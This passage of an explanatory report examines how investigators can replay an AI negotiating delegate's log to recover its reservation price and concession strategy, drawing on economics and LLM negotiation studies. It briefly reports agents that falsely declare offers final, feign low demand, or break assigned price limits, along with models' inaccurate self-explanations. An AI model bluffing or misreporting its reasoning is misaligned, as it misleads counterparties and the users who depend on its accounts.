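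The user can ask the system about three kinds of change: a particular action, such as setting the first pump to 2.5 volts for a short time; a style of behavior, such as acting more cautiously; or a completely different rule, such as switching the pumps between two fixed settings. After the altered period, the original controller takes over again, so the user can compare what follows.

To make the agent more cautious, Kim and colleagues shrink each adjustment. The new action at time t is

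new(t) = new(t − 1) + α × (old(t) − new(t − 1))

where α is between 0 and 1. Applied to the bicycle delegate's offers of $395, $425, $445 and $455 with α at one half, this gives $395, $410, $427.50 and $441.25. The user could then ask whether slower concessions would have led to a better deal. A different rule might be to offer the midpoint between the delegate's last offer and the seller's latest price.

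In the loan example, Wachter and colleagues change the facts and look for a different decision. Kim and colleagues instead change the decisions and look at the consequences. The user in the bicycle example may want both, to learn first why the delegate refused $480 and then whether accepting sooner would have been wise.

Kim and colleagues' system chose the right type of analysis for 97.5% of 90 test questions when the language model, GPT-4.1, had seen a few examples. But they tested it only on the water tanks, where the simulator follows known equations, and nobody has such equations for a seller. The user also has to specify the change. The system can't yet start from a desired result and work back to the actions that would produce it, so it couldn't answer someone who asks how the delegate could have got the bicycle. Kim and colleagues suggest adding this ability in future work.

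### Asking the delegate what it would have accepted

It would take much less work to restore the log and ask the delegate which price it would have accepted. The delegate might even give a counterfactual explanation unprompted, such as "I would have bought it at $470." Researchers have tested similar statements by changing the input as the model suggested and giving the changed input to the same model in a new conversation.

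In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a house with a given area and number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors would sell for more than $1.5 million. The tasks were small enough to get each model's prediction for all 1,600 combinations, so the researchers knew the smallest change that would reverse any prediction. They then asked each model to alter a house so that its own prediction would have been different.

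When the request didn't mention size, the models usually suggested changes that worked but were far too large. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, but in 46% of the cases where it had to make a house expensive enough, it chose the largest one available, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest change that would work, the models' changes were too small. In a task about income, the share of suggestions that worked fell from 97% to 36% on average. Across all the tasks, the models found the smallest change only 15% of the time, even when asked for it.

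A delegate with the same habits might say that it would have bought the bicycle for $300, which is true but useless. It might say $478 if pressed for the highest price it would have accepted, but on the ladder it accepts that price only 35% of the time.

Unstable decisions don't seem to explain these failures. Mayne and colleagues reworded the income task in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, and its predictions changed only in a narrow region near the boundary. Of its original suggestions that had failed, 91% failed under every wording. This is mild evidence against the sceptics, since the model had a fairly consistent boundary but couldn't report it. DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote out its reasoning, and in the 30 examples the researchers read, it never tried to predict its own answer but reasoned as if another model had made the decision. Instructing it to predict its own answer raised its success rate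 only from 21% to 23%.

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten models edit movie reviews and short pairs of sentences to reverse the models' own classifications. The share of edits that worked rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success, but they were looking for changes that both worked and were minimal. Because Kalyvas and colleagues used free text, they could measure how close an edit was to the original but not whether a smaller edit would also have worked.

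How the user asks also matters. When Kalyvas and colleagues told models to identify the reasons for their decision before editing the text, the edits were smaller and better matched human judgments of which words were important, but they reversed the model's decision less often. A user who first asks the delegate to explain its reasons may get a more convincing but less accurate answer. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, likewise found that models' predictions often disagreed with their own counterfactual reasoning.

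None of these experiments involved bargaining, and most of the models are now old. The log also includes a delegate's private reasoning, which may mention a target price. But Mayne and colleagues point out that ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn how it would behave in another conversation.

Karvonen and colleagues used the results of their prompt edits to train models to predict whether a given edit would change the models' own behavior. The trained models predicted this substantially better than untrained ones, including on prompts from a different source. A provider could train a delegate on the results of price ladders in the same way, but Karvonen and colleagues note that anyone who can run the edited prompt does not need the prediction.

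Self-explanations can still be informative without being exact. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that other models predict a model's answers to related questions more accurately when they see its explanation of an earlier answer than when they don't. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations help people as well as models, though how much depended on how the researchers constructed the related questions. Explanations also made people more confident in their predictions, which could be a problem if the delegate names a precise price.

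Asking the delegate about its decision is a reasonable way to decide what to replay. If it answers that it was waiting for a better offer because two rounds remained, the investigator can announce that round four is the last and see whether the acceptance rate rises. If it answers that it would have paid $478, the investigator can add that price to the ladder.

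## How far acceptances and refusals reveal a reservation price

In the invented results for round four, the bicycle delegate accepts $480 in 29% of replays, but in 90% when the marketplace announces that the round is the last. Most of the refusals therefore can't mean that the delegate would rather go without the bicycle than pay $480. It was apparently holding out for a lower price, and a refusal for that reason reveals little about its reservation price.

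### The value of waiting

Suppose the delegate's reservation price is $500 and that, if it refuses in round four, it expects a 60% chance of a later deal at $455. Refusing is then worth 0.6 × ($500 − $455) = $27. Accepting $473 is also worth $27, so the delegate is indifferent between the two at that price. The threshold on the price ladder is therefore $473, although the delegate would pay up to $500 rather than lose the bicycle.

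If q is the chance of a later deal and m is its price, a buyer with reservation price b has the threshold

t = b − q(b − m) = (1 − q)b + qm

The threshold is a weighted average of the reservation price and the price the delegate hopes to get later. When q is 60%, the reservation price has 40% of the weight, so raising it by $10 raises the threshold by $4. Working backwards from the threshold therefore multiplies any error by 2.5. The ladder located the threshold to within about $1.80, which becomes $4.50 for the reservation price, even if the investigator knows q and m exactly. In practice they would have to guess both. If they put q at 50%, a threshold of $473 implies a reservation price of $491, and if they put it at 70%, it implies $515.

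With several rounds left, the continuation value depends on a whole plan of offers. *A Negotiator's Backup Plan* (Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag, 2024) gives a formula for a negotiator that has chosen its offers in advance. The formula multiplies the value of each offer by the chance that the other side refuses all the earlier ones and accepts this one, then adds up the results, with a last term for the value of having no deal. Suppose the delegate thinks the seller has a 40% chance of accepting $455 and, if the seller refuses, a 50% chance of accepting $470. Its continuation value is 0.4 × 45 + 0.6 × 0.5 × 30, which is $27 again. So an investigator who knew both b and V still couldn't tell what the delegate expected the seller to do.

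A fallback also makes bolder offers worthwhile. In an example from Florijn and colleagues, Bo can propose one restaurant to a friend. Bo values sushi at 0.9 and fast food at 0.3, but the friend has a 20% chance of agreeing to sushi and a 90% chance of agreeing to fast food. If Bo would otherwise go hungry, fast food is the better proposal, with an expected value of 0.27 against 0.18 for sushi. If Bo has a meal in the freezer worth 0.2, sushi is better, at 0.34 against 0.29. A delegate with another bicycle in reserve might likewise open low because it would lose little if this deal failed, rather than because it expects the seller to give way.

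### Moving the offer to the last round

In the last round the continuation value is zero, so the threshold equals the reservation price and the investigator doesn't have to guess q or m. The bicycle log has no last round because the seller left after round four, but a replay can create one by adding the marketplace's announcement to the prefix. If the acceptance curve keeps its shape, a 90% acceptance rate at $480 puts the new threshold at about $498.

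The investigator then needs prices on both sides of $500, but in round four any price above $500 would contradict the log. The investigator can instead restart from round two, when the seller's only previous price was $600, and announce that round two is the last. Every price from $460 to $540 then fits the history. The negotiator has no reason to wait for a better offer in a last round, so the threshold should be about $500 in both rounds. If it is $498 in round four but $470 in round two, something other than a fixed reservation price is affecting the answer.

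Experimental economists have a similar problem when they ask people what they would pay, because someone who expects to haggle has a reason to name a low figure. The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, published in 1964, removes that reason. The buyer states the most they would pay, and the experimenter draws a price at random. If the drawn price is no higher than the stated figure, the buyer pays the drawn price, and otherwise there is no sale. A buyer who values a bicycle at $500 but says $473 would miss the chance to buy it if the drawn price were $490, and one who says $520 might have to pay $510. Buyers do best to state their true maximum because the stated figure determines whether they get the bicycle but not what they pay for it.

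The last-round ladder works for the same reason, since the delegate's answer can't change the price and no bargaining follows. The delegate also doesn't need to understand a lottery, because each copy only accepts or refuses one price. Explaining the random draw and asking for a figure would take fewer replays, but the delegate's stated price might again differ from what it would accept.

A last-round offer resembles an ultimatum game, in which some language models refuse offers that would leave them better off. A delegate with that tendency might refuse a price of $490 in the last round even though its limit is $500. Its reservation price would then be below $490 by definition, because it prefers no deal to paying $490, but the user might not share that preference.

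### Whether the delegate believes that an offer is final

When the seller merely calls $480 the final price, the acceptance rate in the invented results rises to 66%, which corresponds to a threshold of about $485. An investigator who treated this as the last round would underestimate the $500 reservation price by about $15. The delegate may doubt that the price is final. If it assigns probability d to bargaining continuing, its threshold is 500 − 27d, so a threshold of $485 implies d is about 56%.

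Some doubt is reasonable, since negotiators do bluff. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, used a language model to compare negotiating agents' public messages with their private reasoning. In 91 of 13,023 turns (0.7%), the model found that an agent had declared an offer final while privately planning to continue. Most turns may not have contained a final offer, so the share of final offers that were bluffs could be higher than 0.7%. The count also doesn't show whether the other side believed the bluffs, and Liang and Xu treat these labels as exploratory.

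A deadline that the marketplace enforces is more convincing than one that the seller only states. The investigator can also remove the counteroffer tool, so that the delegate can only accept or leave, and read the delegate's private reasoning to see whether it noticed the deadline. If it writes that it will try $465 next, the replay hasn't reduced the continuation value to zero.

Changing the deadline can affect the offers as well as the decision to accept. The delegate offered $395, $425 and $445 under a six-round limit. With a four-round limit from the start, it might have raised its offers faster, and the seller might have responded differently. Announcing the new deadline in round four therefore shows which prices the delegate would accept at that point, but not how a four-round negotiation would have gone. Rewriting the original instructions to specify four rounds creates a different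 problem, because the log then contains small raises made close to the deadline. The model might infer from them that the buyer isn't keen.

### What the log reveals without replay

Economists who study real bargaining usually have only the logs, and they have worked out what they can infer from them without a full theory of how people bargain. Haile and Tamer (2003), in *Inference with an Incomplete Model of English Auctions*, assume that bidders never bid more than the item is worth to them and never let a rival win at a price they would be willing to beat. These two assumptions limit what each bidder's valuation could be, even though they don't predict what anyone will bid.

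*How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?* (Freyberger and Larsen, 2024) applies the same idea to eBay negotiations. It assumes that buyers never offer or accept more than the item is worth to them, and never walk away from a price below that.

| What the buyer does | What it implies about the buyer's value |
|---|---|
| Offers or accepts a price | The value is at least that price |
| Refuses a price and makes a counteroffer | Nothing about the price refused |
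| Refuses a price and walks away | The value is at most that price |

The bicycle delegate's highest offer was $455, so its reservation price is at least $455. The log gives no upper limit, even though the delegate refused $500 and $480, because it never walked away. If it had walked away from $480 instead of offering $455, its reservation price would be between $445 and $480. On eBay, the buyer can usually still pay the original list price after bargaining fails, so that price is an upper limit, but for the bicycle it would be $600.

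This "value" already accounts for the buyer's alternatives outside the negotiation. If the bicycle is worth $550 to the user, but buying elsewhere would leave the user $50 better off, the value in this negotiation is $500. Finding the $500 wouldn't reveal either the $550 or the $50.

Larsen (2020), in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, shows why counteroffers make a reservation price hard to infer. He studied about 265,000 attempts to sell used cars, in which an auction produced a first price and the seller could accept it, quit or counter. The share of sellers who accept a given price is a lower bound on the share who value the car at no more than that price. The upper bound adds the cases in which the seller countered or the buyer dropped out first, so the bounds move further apart as sellers counter more often. Among cars sold by dealers, only about 15% of attempts went past the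 seller's first response, so most responses were informative. The bicycle delegate countered every time, so the same method would leave its bounds far apart.

The same reasoning applies to repeated runs of one delegate if its reservation price varies with the random draws. In round four, it accepts $480 in 29% of runs and counters in the other 71%, so the probability that its reservation price is at least $480 could be anywhere from 29% to 100%. In the last round, a refusal ends the negotiation, so the bounds meet at the acceptance rate of 90%. Replay can therefore narrow the bounds by presenting the offer in the last round, when the delegate can no longer counter.

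With many logs, Freyberger and Larsen can narrow the bounds by making stronger assumptions. One is that buyers who open higher have values at least as high as other buyers who face the same list price. If another delegate opened at $380 and later paid $470, the bicycle delegate, which opened at $395, would have to value the bicycle at $470 or more. But this inference fails if the other bicycle was in better condition and the data don't record it. In 12,012 eBay negotiations over 36 products, the strongest assumptions sometimes produced lower bounds above the upper bounds, so they can't all be true. Milder versions, which only require values to be higher on average, didn't produce this contradiction.

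Even these bounds show that a failed negotiation is poor evidence that no deal was possible. For one popular phone, buyers and sellers agreed 27.6% of the time, but Freyberger and Larsen estimate that the buyer valued the phone more than the seller did in at least 50.8% of negotiations. So at least 46% of the possible deals failed. For the median product, this lower bound was 37%. Larsen found that in more than half of the failed used-car negotiations, a deal could have benefited both sides.

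### Preference or competence

Both the bounds and the last-round ladder assume that the delegate knows how to get what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) makes the general objection that behavior alone can't separate what an agent wants from how well it pursues it. Many combinations of aims and abilities lead to the same actions, and choosing the simplest combination doesn't reliably identify the right one.

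For the bicycle, at least three kinds of delegate fit the original ladder.

| Delegate | Threshold with two rounds left | Threshold when round four is the last |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay $500 and weighs the chance of a later deal | $473 | $500 |
| Would pay $473 and ignores the future | $473 | $473 |
| Would pay $500 but fails to take in the new deadline | $473 | $473 |

The patient buyer with a reservation price of $500 and the impatient one with a reservation price of $473 act alike until the investigator changes the deadline. The new deadline distinguishes these two, but not the impatient buyer from the confused one. Even if the threshold stayed at $473 after a clearer announcement, the delegate might still be confused. Each further replay can rule out some explanations, but only if the investigator assumes the delegate understands the new situation.

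Acceptances and offers can mislead for the same reason. In one of Liang and Xu's negotiations, a buyer offered $2,400 for 40 units that it could expect to resell for only $2,160.63. By the usual rule, the offer implies that the units were worth at least $2,400 to the buyer. But the buyer's reasoning mentioned "a small profit margin", so it had apparently miscalculated. Liang and Xu could call this a mistake because they had specified the buyer's payoff. Someone who saw only the buyer's actions might conclude that it had another reason to want the units.

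Liang and Xu told every agent not to accept a loss. The weakest of their three tiers of models reached agreements that lost money for one side 19.2% of the time. The middle tier did so 0.6% of the time, and the top tier never did. It is therefore fairly safe to assume that a price a strong model accepts is within its limit, at least when the instructions state the payoffs as clearly as these did. It is less clear that such models refuse only when they should.

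The distinction matters little to a user who only asks whether the delegate would have taken $470, but more to one who wants to fix the delegate. If the delegate doesn't think the bicycle is worth more than $473, the user could explain the limit better. If it overestimates the chance of a later deal, a better explanation might change nothing, and the user may need a different model or an instruction to settle sooner.

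### Whether delegates weigh the future as the formula assumes

The threshold formula treats the delegate as if it calculated the value of waiting. Liang and Xu's experiment gives some evidence on whether language models do this. In each of 9,840 negotiations, a buyer who knew the demand for a product had up to ten rounds to agree on quantity and payment with a seller who didn't know it. The main instructions gave each side a discount factor, the fraction of its payoff that remained after each round of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a $100 profit would be worth $90 if the agents agreed in round two instead of round one.

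Liang and Xu compared the results with an equilibrium, in which neither side could do better by changing its own strategy. At equilibrium, bargaining would have ended after 1.25 rounds on average, but the models took 2.98. The models did finish sooner when delay reduced profits more, averaging 3.39 rounds when both sides had a discount factor of 0.9 and 2.63 when the buyer's was 0.4. But at 0.4 a buyer keeps only 16% of its profit by round three, so even 2.63 rounds is slow. When Liang and Xu removed discounting from the instructions and the payoffs, the average rose from 3.39 rounds to 4.02.

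The division of the gains also shifted with patience, but by less than predicted. With an impatient buyer and a patient seller, the buyer should have received about 13% of the gains in equilibrium but got 40%. With a patient buyer and an impatient seller, the buyer should have received about 91% but got 71%. Of the factors Liang and Xu varied, patience mattered most, accounting for 90% of the explained variation in the buyer's share. But all the factors together explained only about 15% of the total variation, so you couldn't predict a single negotiation well from how patient a delegate is supposed to be.

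A buyer with high demand can pretend to have low demand to get a better price. The models did this less often when the buyer was most impatient, although in theory that is when it should be most common. By another language model's labels, high-demand buyers pretended in 9.2% of their turns when they were most impatient and in 17.8% when both sides were patient. The models also reasoned differently from each other. Gemini 3 Pro explicitly discussed the two sides' patience, while GPT-5.2 tended to reason about fair splits and covering costs. Neither is among the strongest models now, but a newer delegate could also settle on a price because it seems fair.

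The formula also depends on what the delegate believes about the seller. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested such beliefs with TERMS-Bench, introduced in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*. Models bargained with a simulated counterparty and estimated its reservation price, urgency and attitude. For every leading model, the overall error in these estimates stayed level or grew over ten rounds, even though each round provided more evidence. Giving the models the correct probabilities often helped little. For Claude Opus 4.7, it closed only 1% of the gap between its result and a near-optimal strategy's. So a delegate might misjudge the chance of a later deal, or judge it correctly but not act on it.

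These results make it risky to calculate a reservation price from an ordinary threshold and a theoretical continuation value. The last-round ladder is safer because it doesn't need the continuation value. To check whether the formula describes a particular delegate, an investigator can have the marketplace announce different chances that bargaining will continue after round four. If the chance is c, the threshold should be 500 − 27c, which is $473 when further bargaining is certain, $486.50 when the chance is half, and $500 when there is none. Thresholds close to these values would be good evidence that the delegate takes possible later rounds into account. If the threshold hardly moved, the investigator would have no reason to interpret the $27 as a continuation value.

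### Testing a recovery method against a known limit

Testing whether a method can recover reservation prices requires negotiators whose reservation prices are known. TERMS-Bench scores negotiators, but it could also be used for this. It assigns each agent a reservation price as a hard limit and runs the agent through 1,800 negotiations, with the same starting conditions and random seeds for every agent. A tester could hide the assigned limits, give an investigator the logs, and let them run replays. The tester would then compare the average error of the investigator's estimates with that of a simple guess, such as the agent's highest offer.

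The simulated counterparty would provide an even cleaner test, because Zhang and colleagues also wrote its acceptance rule. It never accepts an offer worse than its reservation price. For other offers, its probability of accepting is

σ(αx + βκ − γ(1 − √(k/K)) + …)

where σ converts any number into a probability, x measures how much better the offer is than the reservation price, κ is the counterparty's urgency, and k is the current round out of K. The constants α, β and γ set the weight of each term, and the dots stand for terms that depend on the agent's recent concessions. The third term makes the counterparty more reluctant early on and disappears in the last round.

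Two simulated sellers can have the same reservation price but accept at different rates because one is in more of a hurry to sell. A good recovery method should report the same price for both, but one that confuses urgency with value will not. The rule would also expose the error in a method that always reports the price with a 50% acceptance rate. In the last round, an urgent seller may accept its reservation price more than half the time and refuse anything lower, so its acceptance rate drops from above 50% to zero without passing through 50%.

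Scoring a method on language models is harder, because the assigned limit is the right answer only if the model acts on it. In Zhang and colleagues' main test, no model broke its limit or another critical rule in more than about 2% of negotiations. But GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, reached a deal in only 52% of the negotiations where one was possible, compared with more than 90% for the others. If GPT-4o-mini refuses acceptable prices even in the last round, a method could describe its behavior correctly and still get a poor score.

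The benchmark also runs its models at temperature 0, so their answers vary little and their thresholds are easier to find than those of a partly random delegate. Some users give no limit, only a few sentences about what they want. A benchmark with assigned limits can't test recovery in that case, because nobody has specified a correct answer.

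## How far replays reveal a concession strategy

Even an exact reservation price wouldn't explain why the bicycle delegate offered $395, $425, $445 and $455 on the way to it. The reason matters to the user because a delegate that copies the seller's concessions will hold out against a stubborn seller, while one that concedes as time passes will raise its offers for any seller who waits.

### Rules that follow the clock and rules that follow the other side

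Programmers wrote concession rules by hand long before language models could bargain. *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents* (Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, 1998) groups these rules, called tactics, into families. A time-dependent tactic concedes as the deadline approaches, whatever the other side does. A behavior-dependent tactic bases each offer on the other side's recent moves. A resource-dependent tactic responds to factors such as the number of other parties still negotiating.

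For a buyer, the simplest time-dependent tactic amounts to

offer at time t = F + (L − F)(t/T)^(1/β)

where F is the first offer, L the buyer's limit and T the time allowed. The number β sets the shape of the curve. When β is 1, the offers rise in a straight line. When β is below 1, the tactic is called boulware, and the buyer holds back until late. With β at 0.5, it has covered only a quarter of the distance to its limit when half the time has gone. When β is above 1, the tactic is called a conceder. With β at 2, the buyer has covered 71% of the distance by the same point. In simulations with long deadlines, Faratin and colleagues found that boulware agents got good prices when they reached a deal but reached fewer deals. Agents that conceded at a steadier rate did better overall.

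The main behavior-dependent tactic is tit-for-tat. One version copies the other side's last concession in dollars, another copies it as a percentage, and a third copies the average percentage over several rounds. An agent can also copy a concession from several steps back, or mix tactics by taking a weighted average of the offers they produce. The weights can change during the negotiation, so an agent might start by imitating the other side and switch to a time-dependent tactic as time runs out.

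In this framework, an agent accepts any price at least as good as the counteroffer it was about to make, so its next offer also determines what it accepts. In round four the bicycle delegate was about to offer $455, so under this rule it would have refused $470, but on the price ladder it accepts $470 in 59% of replays. A language model's offers and acceptances may not follow this rule, so an investigator who has worked out one still has to measure the other.

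### Several rules that fit one log

The delegate's raises of $30, $20 and $10 exactly match both a fixed schedule of offers and a rule of conceding half of what the seller has just conceded.

Other rules come close to matching the delegate's offers. A delegate that closed a quarter of the gap between its last offer and the seller's latest price would have offered $431, $444 and $454 after opening at $395. The time-dependent formula gives $427, $443 and $456 if β is 5/3 and the curve ends at $478 in round six. The delegate's real offers are all multiples of $5, so rounding could account for some of the differences.

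The log also doesn't show where the offers would have stopped. If the raises keep shrinking by $10, the delegate stops at $455, but if it follows the time curve, it continues to $478. Neither figure is necessarily the reservation price, because a buyer willing to pay $500 may never offer that much.

A short log reveals even less. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) tested five rule-based strategies for a freight broker, including boulware, linear and conceder curves, against several types of simulated carrier. All five reached a deal with the cooperative carrier in the first round, so those logs contain no concessions to study.

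A single edit can distinguish between the two rules that fit the bicycle log exactly. The investigator restarts from the end of round two and changes the seller's next price from $500 to $520. Under the fixed schedule, the delegate still offers $445. Under the matching rule, it offers $435, because the seller has conceded $20 instead of $40 and half of that is $10. The gap rule raises the offer to $449, because a higher asking price leaves a wider gap to close.

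Sierra, Faratin and Jennings, in *A Service-Oriented Negotiation Model between Autonomous Agents*, suggested a similar test for use during a negotiation, in which an agent makes some random offers at the start and examines the responses to detect a tit-for-tat opponent. A replay takes only computation and avoids the risk that the other side in a live negotiation accepts a random offer that is bad for the agent.

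The delegate's offers are partly random, so the investigator has to compare averages. Suppose its round-three counteroffers typically vary by about $6 around their mean. With twenty replays at $500 and twenty at $520, the investigator could measure the change in the average offer to within about $4. That is enough to detect a $10 drop, and probably a $5 rise.

An average of $440 at $520 would be harder to interpret. The delegate might give equal weight to the schedule and the matching rule on every run, or it might follow one rule on half the runs and the other on the rest. The individual offers would distinguish the two cases, clustering around $440 in the first and around $435 and $445 in the second.

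### Changing the concession, the round and the deadline separately

In the original log, the seller concedes every round, and each round also brings the deadline closer. A delegate that responds to any one of these changes will appear to respond to all of them, so the investigator has to vary them one at a time. The table shows each rule's output in round three, with the time curve ending at $478 as before.

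| Change before the delegate answers | Fixed schedule | Time curve | Half the seller's concession | Quarter of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the seller asks $500) | $445 | $443 | $445 | $444 |
| The seller asks $520 | $445 | $443 | $435 | $449 |
| The marketplace skips ahead to round four | $455 | $456 | $445 | $444 |
| The marketplace cuts the limit from six rounds to four | $445 | $460 | $445 | $444 |

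Replaying with the new price shows which rules respond to the seller. Skipping a round shows which rules depend on time, and shortening the limit distinguishes a time curve from a schedule that ignores the deadline. Together, the rows distinguish all four rules, which no single row can do.

The delegate can adjust its concessions to the deadline only if it knows how much time is left. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) tests negotiating models under a real-time deadline and varies only whether they can see the time remaining. Its review of earlier work concludes that models can react to explicit signals about time but don't reliably track it themselves. A replay therefore has to display the round number if the marketplace displayed it in the original negotiation, and omit it otherwise, because adding it might create a response to the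 deadline that the delegate never had.

Detecting a delayed response requires a longer replay. A delegate that copies the seller's concessions one round late would answer $520 exactly as it answered $500 and react only in round four. The investigator can script the seller's next few prices and let the delegate answer each one. The scripts could follow the carrier types in the freight study, which include one that concedes only near the deadline and one that starts high and comes down slowly.

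Acceptances also complicate the measurement, because a delegate that accepts makes no counteroffer. When the seller asks $470 in round four, the delegate makes a counteroffer in only about 41% of replays, and it may be bargaining harder in those replays than it usually does. The concession rule is easier to measure at prices the delegate almost always refuses.

### Testing a fitted rule on new replays

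Almost any rule with enough adjustable numbers will fit a handful of offers. Besides its starting point, the time curve has two adjustable numbers, β and the end price, and the bicycle log has only three later offers to fit them to. A better test is to fit the rule to some replays and check whether it predicts others.

The held-out replays need to contain new situations. If the investigator fits a rule to ten replays at $520 and tests it on ten more at $520, the test shows only that the average is stable. Suppose the investigator fits the matching rule to replays with several asking prices and a six-round limit, then tests it on replays where the seller asks $510 and the marketplace cuts the limit to four rounds. The seller has conceded $30, so the rule predicts a raise of $15, to $440. If the delegate's average offer over 20 replays is $452, the rule has missed by $12, which is several times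 the margin of error (under $3). The investigator has probably described the response to the seller correctly but left out the deadline.

Two benchmarks help in judging the rule's error. The first is the error from always predicting the logged $445, because a rule that does no better adds nothing to the log. The second is the delegate's variation between identical replays, about $6, because no rule can predict individual offers much more accurately than that. If the rule's error on held-out replays is close to $6, it is about as accurate as possible for the situations tested. If the error is $15, the delegate is responding to something the rule omits, or to the factors it includes in a more complicated way than the rule describes.

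A rule that passes in some rounds may fail in others because the weights on different tactics can shift over time. A rule fitted to rounds two and three therefore needs a separate test in round five. Training can also change how firmly a model bargains, so a concession rule fitted to one version of a model would be a poor guide to the next. Bergemann and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a small model, first on example negotiations and then by trial and error against GPT-4.1. As a seller facing GPT-4.1, it reached 97% of the possible deals before training, 49% after the first stage and 99% after the second.

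### Curves fitted to house sales

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) fitted concession curves to language models. Each of four small, now outdated OpenAI models bargained with a copy of itself 100 times over a house listed at $240,000. The buyer could pay up to $235,000 and the seller could accept as little as $225,000. The comparison data came from people who had negotiated over the same house.

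The standard time-dependent formula can speed up or slow down, but it can't do both. Shah and colleagues wanted a curve for negotiators who hold firm at first, then concede, then hold firm again. They used

y(x) = d + b tanh(ax − c)

where x is the turn and y the offer. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 in an S shape, so when a and b are positive, the offers move from near d − b to near d + b. The number a sets how quickly they move, and c sets when. (The paper also describes the older formula but swaps its labels, so that "boulware" there means what Faratin and colleagues call a conceder.)

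From the fitted curve, Shah and colleagues calculate a rigidity index for a negotiation of T turns:

index = 1 − 1.32/(|a|T)

The fastest part of the movement takes roughly 1.32/|a| turns. Over six turns, the index is 0.78 when a is 1, meaning concessions come in a short burst, and 0.12 when a is 0.25, meaning they are gradual. In natural-language negotiations, the median index was 0.64 for human buyers and 0.72 for human sellers. The models ranged from 0.008 for GPT-4.1-mini as buyer to 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini as seller.

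The index measures when a negotiator concedes, so reading it as a measure of firmness can be misleading. GPT-4.1-mini's buyers had a median opening offer of $225,000 and a median final price of $225,000. They typically conceded very little, yet they score as the least rigid negotiators in the study. The paper also describes the index as the share of turns in which an agent repeats an offer or refuses to concede, which is a different quantity.

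It is also unclear how well the S-curve predicts offers. It has four adjustable parameters, and the negotiations averaged only about five or six turns. Shah and colleagues don't report how closely the curves fit or whether they predict offers left out of the fitting. An investigator could use replay to test the curve's predictions by extending a negotiation or repeating it with different prices from the other side.

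The study is more informative about influences that a formula based on time and concessions leaves out, such as a description of the house. In a second experiment, Shah and colleagues changed the two sides' alternatives and time pressure, and either included or removed a description of the house and recent sale prices nearby. With the description, GPT-4.1-mini's median price stayed between $230,000 and $233,800 across six combinations of strong and weak parties. Without it, the median was $225,000 in all six. Removing the description lowered the median by at least $5,000, while changing the balance of power moved it by at most $3,800.

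The instructions might also explain the buyers' low openings. The buyer prompts that Shah and colleagues print for the second experiment give a target price of $225,000, so the buyers who opened at $225,000 there may have repeated a number from their instructions. Shah and colleagues instead take the $225,000 openings as evidence that the models fix on an extreme of the bargaining range. An investigator could replay the opening with a target of $228,000 and see whether the first offer rises to match.

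### Five models against each other

Bergemann and colleagues' tournament shows how much a model's concessions and results can depend on its opponent. Five of the leading models in 2025 negotiated over the same 600 products in every pairing, as both buyer and seller. In a third of the 15,000 negotiations, no price could satisfy both sides.

OpenAI's o3 opened as a seller at about three times its reservation price, while the other four models opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded an average of 55% of the remaining distance to that price per round, the fastest rate of any seller. As a buyer it conceded 47% per round, the slowest rate of any buyer. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded 67% as a buyer and got only 24% of the available gains, compared with 47% for o3. It also reached 86% of the possible deals, compared with 98% for o3. If the bicycle delegate's reservation price is $500, its raises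 covered 29%, 27% and 18% of the remaining distance, less than any of these averages.

An average concession rate doesn't identify a buyer's rule, because different rules can produce the same average. A buyer that conceded 47% of the remaining distance every round would cover 72% of it in two rounds and 85% in three, but a buyer that made one large concession and then small ones could have the same average. All five models also had instructions that recommended ambitious openings and steadily smaller concessions, so tapering may reflect the prompt. Differences between the models are better evidence about the models themselves, because they all had the same advice.

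A rule that scales with price might describe the stronger models. When Bergemann and colleagues divided the products into five groups by the buyer's reservation price, o3's share of the gains as a buyer stayed between 44% and 50%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's share rose from 17% for the cheapest group to 30% for the most expensive. This suggests that percentages measured in negotiations over a bicycle could also apply to a sofa for o3 but not for Flash, although shares of the gains are only indirect evidence about individual offers.

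The opponent affected results more than the price did. As a buyer, o3 got 62% of the gains against DeepSeek-V3 but 32% against another copy of itself. Whether a model kept to its limit, which most formulas treat as a fixed boundary, also depended on the opponent. When a deal was possible, no model broke its limit in more than 0.7% of negotiations. When no deal was possible, GPT-4.1 as a seller accepted a price below its limit in 2.3% of negotiations on average, but in 11.5% of those against o3. A rule fitted to replays with a mild seller could therefore miss what the delegate does against a tougher one.

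### Knowing what the other side wants without using it

A delegate's private reasoning often explains its concessions, but *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be careful about basing the decision rule on that explanation. In the study, copies of the open model Qwen3-235B negotiated a car purchase with ten terms, including price, delivery, color and warranty. Some agents received a ranked list of what the other side wanted.

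The informed agents used the list when they reasoned. By the middle of the negotiation, more than 70% of informed buyers' inferences about the seller's main priorities were correct. But the information didn't reliably help the side that had it. When only the seller knew the other side's preferences, the buyer's average result rose from 0.65 to 0.72, on a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is ideal, while the seller's fell from 0.45 to 0.40. With 100 negotiations in each condition, the seller's loss could be due to chance, but the buyer's gain probably isn't.

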